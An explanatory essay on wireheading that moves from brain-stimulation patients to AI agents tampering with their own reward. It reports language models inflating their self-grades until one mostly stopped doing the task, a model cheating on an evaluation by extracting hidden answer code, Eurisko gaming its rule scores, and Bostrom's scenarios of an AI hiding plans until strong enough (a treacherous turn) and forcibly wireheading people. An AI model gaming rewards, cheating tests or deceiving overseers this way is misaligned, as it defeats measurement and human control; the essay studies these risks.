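If people judged every change only by their present wants, they would have to refuse many changes that they would later be glad of. A woman of twenty-five may love travelling, work late most nights, and find babies dull. Ten years later she has a daughter, hasn't left the country since the birth, and wouldn't go back to her old life. Hardly anyone thinks she wronged herself by having a child, although many of her earlier wants went unmet.

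Yampolskiy observes that people dislike it when someone changes their values directly but rarely mind when it happens indirectly and gradually, as through advertising, government education and brainwashing. Brainwashing is an odd example because most people mind it very much, which suggests that slowness isn't what makes a change acceptable. If the surgeon turned Judith's current up a little each month for ten years, she would end up in the same place. A sudden change can also be acceptable, as when parents say they fell in love with their child in an afternoon, which they often do.

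Consent is a better test. The woman of twenty-five may have chosen to have a baby knowing roughly how it changes people and hoping it would change her in the same way. People often want to be rid of wants they have, as when a smoker wishes he didn't crave cigarettes. When someone already wants the change, their values before and after it don't conflict over whether it should happen. But many children are unplanned, and few people think their parents' love is suspect because they didn't choose the change.

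I think the main difference is what the later approval depends on. A mother who says she is glad she had her daughter is responding to the daughter. She could have regretted it, as some parents do, though few say so. She also keeps most of her old wants in some form, so she can still miss the travelling and weigh it against what she got instead. Her gladness is therefore some evidence that the change was good for her, though hormones and the wish to sound like a good mother make it weaker than it looks.

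Judith would be glad of the implant whether her son was thriving or in hospital, and even if the surgeon had lied to her about everything except the pleasure. Because she would have approved regardless, her approval is no evidence of whether she chose well. The same is true of Sotala's patient who clings to his pain.

Her later feelings may still have value. If pleasure is good in itself, a hedonist can say that her year of bliss is good whatever she thinks of it. But he has to argue directly that pleasure is good in itself, and her being pleased with the decision doesn't support that claim.

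### The patient who asked to be a little happier

Doctors have already faced a small version of this problem. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety. Surgeons had put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens a few years earlier, and the stimulation had worked rather well on his symptoms. When the battery needed changing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

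| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety shot back up. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which also drained the $5,000 battery less. The next day, before going home, he asked whether they could turn the voltage up. He felt fine, but he thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

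Synofzik refused, telling the man that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that a person should leave room for moods to rise and fall, so that good events could still feel good. The patient gave in and agreed to come back for check-ups. He soon stopped coming, and the doctors lost track of him. Frank wonders whether he found someone more willing to do what he asked.

Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012). They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people, but they had practical worries. A change of settings can turn a welcome lift in mood into mania, so doctors would have to assess how each patient was doing in different parts of life. There was also no good evidence that the extra happiness from stimulation helped anyone, while the treatment carried a risk of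 serious harm and a high cost.

The cost argument is weak for this man, because he already had the expensive implant. The risk was serious, since 5 volts had brought his anxiety back and 4 volts was only one step below. But he had asked for only a little more, and Nautilus doesn't mention anyone trying 3.3 volts.

The three also wrote that doctors don't have to exceed the established therapeutic level just because a patient wants it, and that patients don't decide how to set a heart pacemaker. Frank replies that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. She has a point, but someone can know his own mood well and still miss how it affects his family, as some of the Parkinson's patients did.

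The Dutch ethicist Maartje Schermer has examined a similar case in more detail. A young woman had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and her compulsions did not improve when her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, switched on the current. But she suddenly felt very happy and begged him to leave the settings alone. Denys told her that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and turned the device off.

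Schermer thinks he was probably justified, but she isn't satisfied with his reason, because doctors already do many things besides treating disease. She doubts that the woman was really better off. Following the philosopher L. W. Sumner, she holds that well-being means being satisfied with one's life while knowing the truth about it and judging it by one's own values. The woman felt marvellous, but her compulsions presumably still kept her from much of what she wanted to do. Schermer expects that if the woman understood this, she would probably conclude that the current hadn't improved her life much. But Schermer allows that the woman might disagree, since someone who has tried everything else might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to being both disabled and miserable. It would then be paternalistic to insist that she suffer.

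This doubt applies less to the German man. His symptoms were largely under control, so his good mood would have matched a real improvement in his life.

Schermer also asks whether a request made under stimulation is the patient's own, since the stimulation might have produced her wish to continue it. Some philosophers say that, for it to be her own, the patient must approve of a change in personality before it happens. Schermer sides with those who think approval afterwards is enough, as long as the patient knows how the change came about, identifies with it, and hasn't had it forced on her. Even then, Schermer adds, a doctor doesn't have to do whatever a competent patient asks.

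Her test seems too easy to pass. A surgeon who could change what Judith wants could also make her identify with the result, even after he explained how he had done it. She might have consented to a small improvement in mood and ended up with different values, and she would still approve. Schermer remarks that it would be reassuring if a patient approved both with the device on and with it off. That is a more useful test, and I would require it for anything permanent.

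The German man came fairly close to meeting it. He made his request at 3 volts, a day after experiencing 4, in an ordinary mood that his doctor had helped to choose, and he didn't ask for the maximum. Nobody seems to have asked him the question with the current off, but his illness might then have returned and distorted his answer too.

Because Judith is well, she could have the implant for a month, spend the next month without it, and decide at the end of the second. If she still wanted it then, her request would deserve far more weight than anything she said with the current on. But a month might be too short for her concern for her son to fade, and after the permanent operation nobody could ask her again with the current off.

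## Whether an AI trained on reward would wirehead itself

Judith needs a surgeon to give her permanent pleasure, but an AI that can edit files might be able to raise its own reward without help. Whether it would do so depends on what it values, which might be its reward signal or states of the world as its own model represents them. "Values" here means only that the agent scores possible outcomes and picks the action with the best expected score, whether or not it feels anything.

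Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent that values the reward will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensors to always report the maximum reward, and then it has no reason to play well. An agent that values winning positions on the board would gain nothing by altering its sensors. They compare this to the debate about Nozick's experience machine, which an agent would enter if it valued reward but not if it valued the state of the world.

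### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach it. Each time the agent acts in the world, it also gives the box a program to run. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. They asked what four kinds of agent would do with the box. All four are variants of AIXI, an idealised learner that no real computer could run, and all have explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

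The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its input, so it programs the box to show a constant 1. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if we generously assume a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

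p > 1/(2 − r)

An AI that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will switch by the time it is about 67 percent sure of the box, but one that expects 0.9 may not switch until it is about 91 percent sure.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose it needs five steps to reach the goal and three to fake the observations with the box. It will then use the box if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the box exists. The name "goal-seeking" is slightly misleading, because the agent values seeing evidence of success, even if that evidence is false. It resembles the man who went to bed pleased because the tracking page showed "delivered", except that the agent faked the evidence itself.

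The prediction-seeking agent gets a higher score for correctly predicting its next input. It makes the box produce an easily predictable sequence, which blocks any input from the world that might surprise it.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It scores by ruling out theories about its environment, so it learns most from observations it didn't expect. The agent programs whatever the box shows, so it learns very little about the outside world by using it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to the real world, but few people want an AI only so that it can satisfy its own curiosity.

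The agents use the box in ways that correspond to different operations on Judith. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward and still receives accurate information about the world, as Judith would with direct stimulation. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace what they observe, which is closer to simulated experience. Ring and Orseau think these two agents are more like human drug users than the reinforcement-learning agent is, because they stop themselves from observing the world.

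Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with the box already gets the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only through a change that stops it from using the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. Judith in her bliss would depend on nurses and probably couldn't defend herself, but a capable machine could still plan, so we can't assume that an AI that wireheads itself would be passive. Yampolskiy warns that such a machine might subdue or kill people to keep control of its reward.

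### Machines that would refuse

An agent that values outcomes in the world has a reason not to tamper with its reward. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, imagines a chess machine that values the total number of games it will win in future. A counter in its memory tracks its wins, and raising the counter without playing would be the machine's equivalent of pressing the rat's lever. But the machine has a model of itself and the world, which it uses to predict that a version of itself that spends its time raising the counter would win fewer games. It therefore works hard to avoid becoming that version, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

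In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) describes how to build this kind of valuing into an agent that has to learn about its surroundings. He uses his own dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness and judges it by his model of the house rather than by what he can currently see. Watching a film changes what he sees, but he knows that films are make-believe, so he doesn't revise his beliefs about the dogs.

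A model-based utility function works in two steps. The agent first uses its past actions and observations to infer the most probable model of its environment. It then scores the states in that model, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a cleaning robot gives a clean room a score of 1 and a dirty room 0. If it is 90 percent sure that the room is clean, its current score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

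The robot could not raise its score to 1 by taping a photograph of a spotless room over its camera. Its model includes its own actions, so it would know it was looking at a photograph. Dewey, whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes the same point about any agent that tampers with its sensors. The tampering becomes part of the agent's history, so a well-designed agent will stop relying on the sensors' readings.

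Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples, not a proof that covers a broad class of agents. His proposal also requires the designer to write a utility function that refers to things such as people or clean rooms before the agent has learned a model that contains them. The designer can supply descriptions and pictures for the agent to match against its model later, but they may match nothing. Everitt and Hutter point out that some utility functions may directly favour self-delusion, so model-based utility doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse to wirehead. A machine that valued only a high number in its own memory, for example, would be like Judith's neighbour who wants only pleasure.

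Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s, showed how a system could go wrong without any such understanding of itself. Lenat designed it to make discoveries and let it change its own rules and goals. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had come to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule arose that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of the sources of their success, which soon earned it a very high rating too. Lenat solved the problem by putting the code that scored the rules where Eurisko couldn't change it. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but thinks a superintelligent one would probably get around it.

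His objection to the Gandhi story, that nobody can predict such a change perfectly, also applies to the chess machine. If an agent correctly predicted the effects of changing its reward function 99 percent of the time, it would still get one such decision in a hundred wrong. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, he says, so it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

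This calculation exaggerates the danger because it counts every decision as a self-modification and every mistake as an unsafe change. A machine might rewrite itself only once a month, test each change on a copy first, and reject any change it didn't understand. But if an agent makes a million changes to itself, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 63 percent. A single mistake might be permanent, because an agent that had come to value only its counter would have no reason to change back.

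Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model of the world would have simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true of gross errors, but an agent could understand pistols and still misjudge an unfamiliar change to its own code. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that even without serious errors, a learned model is only an approximation, because the agent has limited experience and computing power.

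Yampolskiy suggests that the chess machine could also fail by coming to understand its own design fully. It might then conclude that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and swap chess for something easier. But its utility function assigns value only to winning games, not to fulfilling goals in general. Yampolskiy's worry applies only to an agent like one of Rawls's "bare persons", who would give up any attachment for a more satisfying one.

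### Using reward as evidence

An agent that values the world needs a utility function, and writing one for a vague aim such as making people happy is very hard. Rewarding good results is much easier, but it may produce an agent with an incentive to seize the reward. Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning as a way to avoid both problems. The agent assumes a true utility function exists but doesn't know what it is, and treats each reward as evidence about it. If a chess referee gives the agent a reward of 1 after a checkmate, it learns that checkmates are probably good.

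This isn't enough by itself, because an agent may be able to manipulate its own evidence. Suppose Judith isn't sure whether her son wants to live with his relatives. She could pay him to say he is delighted and take his answer as proof, but it wouldn't tell her what he wants.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one. It is considering two possible utility functions:

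| | Probability that it is the true one | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor read 1, its "evidence" will be a reward of 1 in a lost position. Only the second function fits that evidence, so the agent will become certain that losing is good and value the result at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. It therefore loses deliberately, even though it initially believed that losing was probably bad.

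Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by restricting which actions the agent may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent predicts how likely it is to observe each reward there, and how likely that reward would be given its current beliefs about the true utility function. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. If it rigs the sensor, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but that reward has only a 1/3 chance under its beliefs about the utility function, so the action is forbidden. Losing honestly is allowed, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

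Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the reward drops out of the agent's calculation, so it picks the action with the best expected result according to its current beliefs about what is valuable. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, just as a person can learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking inside, though not by deciding to look.

They also tested the rule in a toy model with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always went to a state that falsely showed the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an undistorted reward.

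The designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering with a sensor. But the proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it requires the agent's two sets of beliefs to agree whenever nothing is distorting the reward. The design also doesn't stop someone else from tampering with the agent. Everitt and Hutter call their results a tentative starting point.

### Whether training creates a desire for reward

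So far we have assumed that we know what the agent values. Engineers who train an AI by reward choose the reward, but they don't directly set the values the AI ends up with. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such an AI need not come to value reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward.

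Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led you to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it would be fun to see my friends". Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward, so you become keener on pizza and friends. You would become keener on reward itself mainly if you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Similarly, a robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin has probably been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens whatever makes it tidy up.

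Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the most rewarding course of action, but only under conditions that don't hold in real life. If they did hold for people, Turner says, you would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. But a drug you have never tried has never strengthened any of your habits. By the time you understand what it would do, you care about other things, such as your dog, and you can see that you would neglect them if you became addicted. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. A tidying robot that understood its reward button could refuse to press it for the same reason, because afterwards it would leave the rubbish on the floor.

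People and machines need not desire what shaped their desires, as in Silverstein's account of how desires form. Turner uses this point against the claim that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimizers. Evolution selected for animals that spread their genes, but people who use contraception are evidently pursuing something else.

He concedes that some people do value reward for its own sake, and that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. So he expects intelligent systems to care about reward somewhat, but not mainly. He also accepts that an AI that came across its reward button early in training might get hooked, and advises keeping the button out of its reach, as one keeps cocaine out of a crib.

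Turner's essay did not cover language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before reward training. That text already includes discussion of reward and of machines that seek it, so reward training could strengthen that kind of thinking from the start. Partly for this reason, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

His argument also doesn't explain why people sometimes accept the feeling alone. A mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but she may spend an evening on a crossword that is no use to anyone. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, explained this by proposing that the brain rewards certain basic things, such as clearing up a confusion or being admired by people who matter to you. On his account, the mathematician wasn't born wanting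 the proof, but wants it because it would bring both of these rewards. People pursue such basic rewards by whatever route they can find, including puzzles and status-seeking.

Byrnes then varies the offer. He expects her to accept a pill that would somehow lead her to figure out something important and be admired for it, even if not for the Riemann hypothesis, because she would assume she was going to solve some other problem. She would refuse a false memory of the proof, because she would have figured out nothing and nobody would admire her. She would also refuse a pill that gave her only an equally good feeling, because it would sound like cocaine. If someone secretly told her the proof and let her take the credit, she might accept, as some people would, or she might find admiration on false pretences unappealing.

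People choose a plan if the thought of it appeals to them now, usually because it involves things that came just before reward in the past. A drug they have never tried has no such history, so they can understand exactly how it works and still not want it. Once they try it, their brain links it to reward and they want it again. This would explain why Judith could refuse the implant beforehand and refuse to give it up a year later.

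Another participant in the discussion objected that this makes safety delicate. A fairly dim agent would be content with videos of its reward button, a cleverer one would want someone to press the real button, and one slightly cleverer than that might notice the wire behind the wall. Byrnes replied that an agent that values having the button pressed has no reason to short the wire, since doing so would make it stop caring about the button. An AI that refuses to wirehead itself could still be extremely dangerous, however. Byrnes expects such an agent to seize the button if it can, and he knows of no reward that would reliably stop a superintelligent agent from trying to kill its users.

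### Language models that grade their own work

David Africa and Hans Ting tested what happens when the reward is within reach throughout training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) begins with a formal condition. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that some action always yields the full 1 however badly the work has gone, and that honest work yields at most some lower amount, R. Suppose too that the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. If it always manipulates the reward, its total is

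1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If the agent works honestly once and then does whatever earns the most reward, it gets at most R + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating the reward from the start earns at least 1 − R more, which is greater than zero, however much the agent cares about the future. The proof is simple because it relies on strong assumptions, including that no one will notice the manipulation and stop it.

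Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, an external score set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

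The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the real score of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Llama had mostly stopped doing the task. Mistral did better on arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75 while still inflating its grades. A model can therefore learn to do the work and to cheat at the same time.

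The reward accounted for only part of the inflation. For summaries, self-grades exceeded real scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence. Some of it may come from the scoring method, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and so can give a good summary a low score for using different words. The results were clearer for film reviews, where the excess was about 0.20 when self-grades set the reward and close to zero or negative when they didn't.

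This is good evidence that training a model on a reward it can set for itself will produce manipulation, but much weaker evidence that the model wants reward. Each time Llama gave itself a high grade, training made high grades more likely, which would happen even if Llama had no concept of reward. Turner's argument survives, because Africa and Ting let the model control its own reward during training. But the experiment makes his argument less reassuring, since engineers increasingly use models' judgements of their own work in training.

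The models were also very small by current standards, and a larger one might not inflate its grades, or might do so less obviously. Africa and Ting warn that even when grades are separated from rewards, a model that understands its situation might exaggerate the quality of its work to influence whether its developers release it.

### Why cheating on a test is different

Much more capable models do cheat on tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted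 hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, the standard method | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Even the standard method gave a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours.

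Cheating of this kind is not wireheading, because it usually leaves the measurement working. A student who steals the answers still has to hand in a paper to be marked, while one who changes the mark in the school's computer doesn't need to sit the exam. In the examples METR describes, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly resembled the first student, looking for information that would help it pass. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means getting a reward in ways its designers didn't intend, but they note that wireheading needs a different remedy. A better test may stop a model from stealing answers, but a model that can rewrite its own score will do so on any test.

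METR was also testing a model that had finished training, so the model presumably received no reward for a good result. It may have cheated out of habits that training had strengthened, or because it was trying to pass by any means. Neither explanation requires it to value a reward signal, and we can't tell from its behaviour on the test which is correct.

### A reward that nobody feels

Judith and the chess machine can both refuse to wirehead because they judge the change by the values they already have. Byrnes's account of why people avoid untried drugs would also apply to an AI that learned in a similar way.

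The comparison is weaker for how wireheading would feel. Omohundro, quoted on GreaterWrong, suggests that human pleasure may be what it feels like when the brain assesses something as highly valuable. A machine could make the same assessment without feeling anything. Yampolskiy knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain, and saw no reason to think that losing points would be painful for a system. The size of a reward signal is not evidence of pleasure, though nobody has proved that machines can't feel.

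The cocaine users who pressed a button for a dose too small to feel are therefore probably a closer human comparison than the patients who smiled when the current came on, because the dose strengthened their behaviour without giving them an experience to enjoy. But the cocaine users could still feel other things, which may not be true of Llama.

This difference affects whether wireheading could benefit the one who does it. A hedonist who recommends the implant to Judith can't say that a language model benefits from giving its own bad summary the top score, unless the model feels something when it does.

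## What goes wrong when an AI is told to make people happy

An AI that values the state of the world has a reason not to tamper with its own reward, but that reason may not stop it from tampering with people's brains. Suppose a government tells a very capable AI to make everyone in the country as happy as possible. The AI gains nothing from false reports about Judith, because its score depends on how happy she really is. But the surgeon's implant would make her happier than clean water and a thriving son could, so the AI has a reason to give it to her whether or not she consents.

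The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book on the subject, explains that the AI does what people asked for, but the best way to do it is one that nobody foresaw and that does great harm. The plan is perverse only by human standards. According to an IEET essay on the book, people overlook such plans because of habits of thought that an AI may not have.

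### Why brains are easier to change than lives

A programmer can't simply tell a computer to care about happiness. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, notes that programming languages have no such term, and that it doesn't help to define happiness by other human concepts, such as enjoyment. The definition has to end in something the machine can process. In practice the programmer will probably choose something measurable, such as smiles, answers to a questionnaire, or activity in the brain's pleasure circuits. All of these come late in a chain of causes:

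clean water, friends, useful work → good days → pleasure in the brain → smiles and cheerful answers

The AI can intervene anywhere along the chain, and the later it does so, the less can go wrong. Suppose that Judith's happiness is now 5 out of 10, and that the AI could raise it to 8 by improving her life. This would take five separate improvements, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and she stays at 5 unless all five succeed. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so her expected happiness is

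0.59 × 8 + 0.41 × 5 = about 6.8

An implant needs only one operation. If that operation also has a 90 percent chance of raising her happiness to 10, her expected happiness is at least 9, even if failure would leave her at 0. A strong optimiser, a system that searches a huge number of plans and picks the one with the highest score, will choose the implant. It would choose the implant even if both plans were certain to work, because people get used to good fortune and even a good life has bad days. The instruction does not rank one route to happiness above another.

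A weaker AI would give no sign that it might wirehead people. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in the intended ways, by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making money, and the sponsor is more pleased with every improvement. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centres would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. If it isn't yet strong enough to get its way, it may hide the idea until it is. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

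The argument assumes a device far better than existing electrodes, which don't reliably produce even moderate pleasure. Without such a device, an AI might make people happiest by improving their lives. But it would also have a reason to invent the device.

### Four bad ways to make everyone happy

Yampolskiy imagines that scientists order a superintelligent machine to "make all people happy". They have in mind things like health, wealth and loving relationships, but he lists four other things it might do:

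- kill everyone, since if there are no people, there are no unhappy ones
- force a lobotomy on every man, woman and child
- have surgeons fix a permanent smile on every face
- give everyone a daily cocktail of drugs, including cocaine, methamphetamine and ecstasy

He says there are infinitely many other methods, and that the machine's only question is which is fastest or cheapest.

These failures have different causes. The surgery works only if the machine counts smiles as happiness. The lobotomies and the drugs probably wouldn't keep people very happy for long, since drugs lose their effect, so a machine that aimed at lasting pleasure would reject them. Killing everyone meets the goal only because of the word "all". A programmer could prevent that by asking for the greatest total happiness instead, but then the machine has a reason to produce as many happy minds as it can. Reason's *Will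 Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, describes a version in which the machine fills vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and keeps them dosed with bliss-inducing chemicals. If the programmer asks for the highest average happiness, the machine can raise the average by getting rid of unhappy people.

Direct stimulation is the hardest case because the AI makes no mistake about what happiness is. If hedonism about well-being is true, the AI that gives Judith the implant has done what is best for her. People call the result perverse because they also want things other than pleasure, which the instruction didn't include.

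### Why the obvious repairs fail

The simplest repair is to forbid the bad method, but each new rule excludes only one plan. The AI then moves to the next best, which may be one that nobody has thought of. IEET recounts Bostrom's example of an AI told to make people smile, which might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can put electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leave them in a "bliss loop".

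A programmer might instead tell the AI to make people feel loved, which is richer than pleasure but still a feeling. The AI could show Judith a simulated son who hugs her every morning, or make her certain that someone loves her without showing her anybody. If the programmer asks that people really be loved, the AI can't satisfy the request with an illusion, but it could alter the brains of Judith's neighbours until they adored her.

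An AI told to satisfy people's preferences could change the world to fit the preferences or change the preferences to fit the world. Judith wants the lead pipes out of the ground, and changing how she feels won't remove them. The AI could dig up thousands of miles of pipe, or it could make people stop minding about lead. Yampolskiy remarks that unless something outside the system checks people's values, changing them to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit them. A machine could then make humanity perfectly happy with the universe as it is and collect its reward without difficult work. People strongly prefer to have the world changed, but the machine could change that preference too.

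In a very short story by T. Stoklosa, published in *Nature* in 2010, a superintelligence has reduced every human question to how to be in heaven without having to die first. It finds that a living brain can't stay in constant pleasure because it needs contrast. The machine concludes that people need to be redesigned, and it already has a design.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve is no safer. Judith would approve of the implant once she had it, and a machine that replaced her values could make her approve of anything. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that aims to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code, and might do better by rewiring their brains than by improving the code. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes this example to criticise it.

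Loosemore, then at Wells College, asks why an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers would rewire them before asking. Asking for approval beforehand is indeed a better rule than seeking it afterwards, because an AI that may never act until it has an answer can't use surgery to get a yes. But the rule has to be a strict limit on what the AI does. If approval only adds to the AI's score, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. The AI would also choose how to word the question. It might get Judith's agreement by asking, "Would you like never to suffer again?" without mentioning her son.

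### Hibbard's rule: judge the future by present values

In 2001 Hibbard made the kind of proposal Yampolskiy warns about. He suggested that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that its designers should use this to reinforce its behaviour. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he admits that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. He illustrates this with a robot that first gets its reward by helping a man with his work, then performs brain surgery on him so that the reward continues whether or not it helps.

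His solution is to separate the time of the outcome from the time of the values that judge it. An AI considering what to do predicts the future that each action would lead to. The people in that future may have values that the AI has changed, so it ignores their opinion and scores the future by the values people hold now. If there are N people, the score of a future F is

U(F) = [V₁(F) + V₂(F) + … + V_N(F)] / N

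where V₁ is the value that the first person, as she is today, puts on her own situation in that future, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI is considering two futures for Judith:

| Future | Score by her present values | Score by her values in that future |
|---|---|---|
| The AI replaces the pipes and leaves her mind alone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The AI removes her concern for others and gives her permanent pleasure | 0.1 | 1 |

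An AI that uses the right-hand column will operate on her, and one that uses the middle column will replace the pipes. The second AI gains nothing by making her easier to please, because what counts is her opinion before it acts.

Nobody could ask real people about every future an AI might consider, so Hibbard would have it use models of them instead. The first-stage system only watches and learns while people talk to many separate assistants. Each assistant deals with one person, so it never learns enough about society to be dangerous. The second-stage system acts. For each future it considers, it has the model of present-day Judith explore a simulation and then score that future. Parents or guardians answer for small children.

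Hibbard also closes other loopholes. The list of people whose scores count is fixed at the present, so the AI can't raise the average by creating people who are easily satisfied. Anyone who would be dead in a possible future is counted as giving it a score of 0, because if the dead were left out, the AI could raise the average by killing discontented people. He also gives extra weight to improvements for people with low scores, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts for more than one from 0.8 to 0.9.

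One weakness is that present-day Judith judges a future by looking at it, not by living it. Hibbard concedes that this is less accurate, though he expects people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. The difference matters most for permanent pleasure. A simulation would show Judith a woman lying in bed while nurses feed her, but not how the woman feels, so a hedonist could fairly complain that the method is biased against such a life.

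A deeper problem is that the rule may block moral growth. Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to run the world today. An AI built this way in 1800 might have kept serving the values of people who accepted slavery long after their descendants came to find it monstrous. He therefore wants the AI to relearn people's values at regular intervals, perhaps at every step. He thinks an AI stuck with outdated values is riskier than one whose values can change.

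Updating the values partly brings back the problem that Hibbard's rule had removed. At each step the AI still judges by the values people hold at that moment, so it has no direct reason to make them easier to please. But if its actions change people's values as a side effect, it will judge by the changed values next time. People might approve of every step and still end up in a situation that the first generation would have rejected. An AI that foresaw the updates might also try to stop people from changing their minds, because its next version would no longer pursue what it values now, which is also Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill. Hibbard builds the updates into the design so that the AI doesn't get to decide whether they happen, but it might still influence what people believe before each update.

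### Learning values, and extrapolating them

Hibbard, like several others, proposes that an AI learn values from people, because people are bad at writing their values down. In one experiment he describes, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which they preferred. The researchers then sometimes secretly handed over the other photograph, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. Translation programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than those that followed rules written by expert linguists, and Hibbard expects learning to work better for values too.

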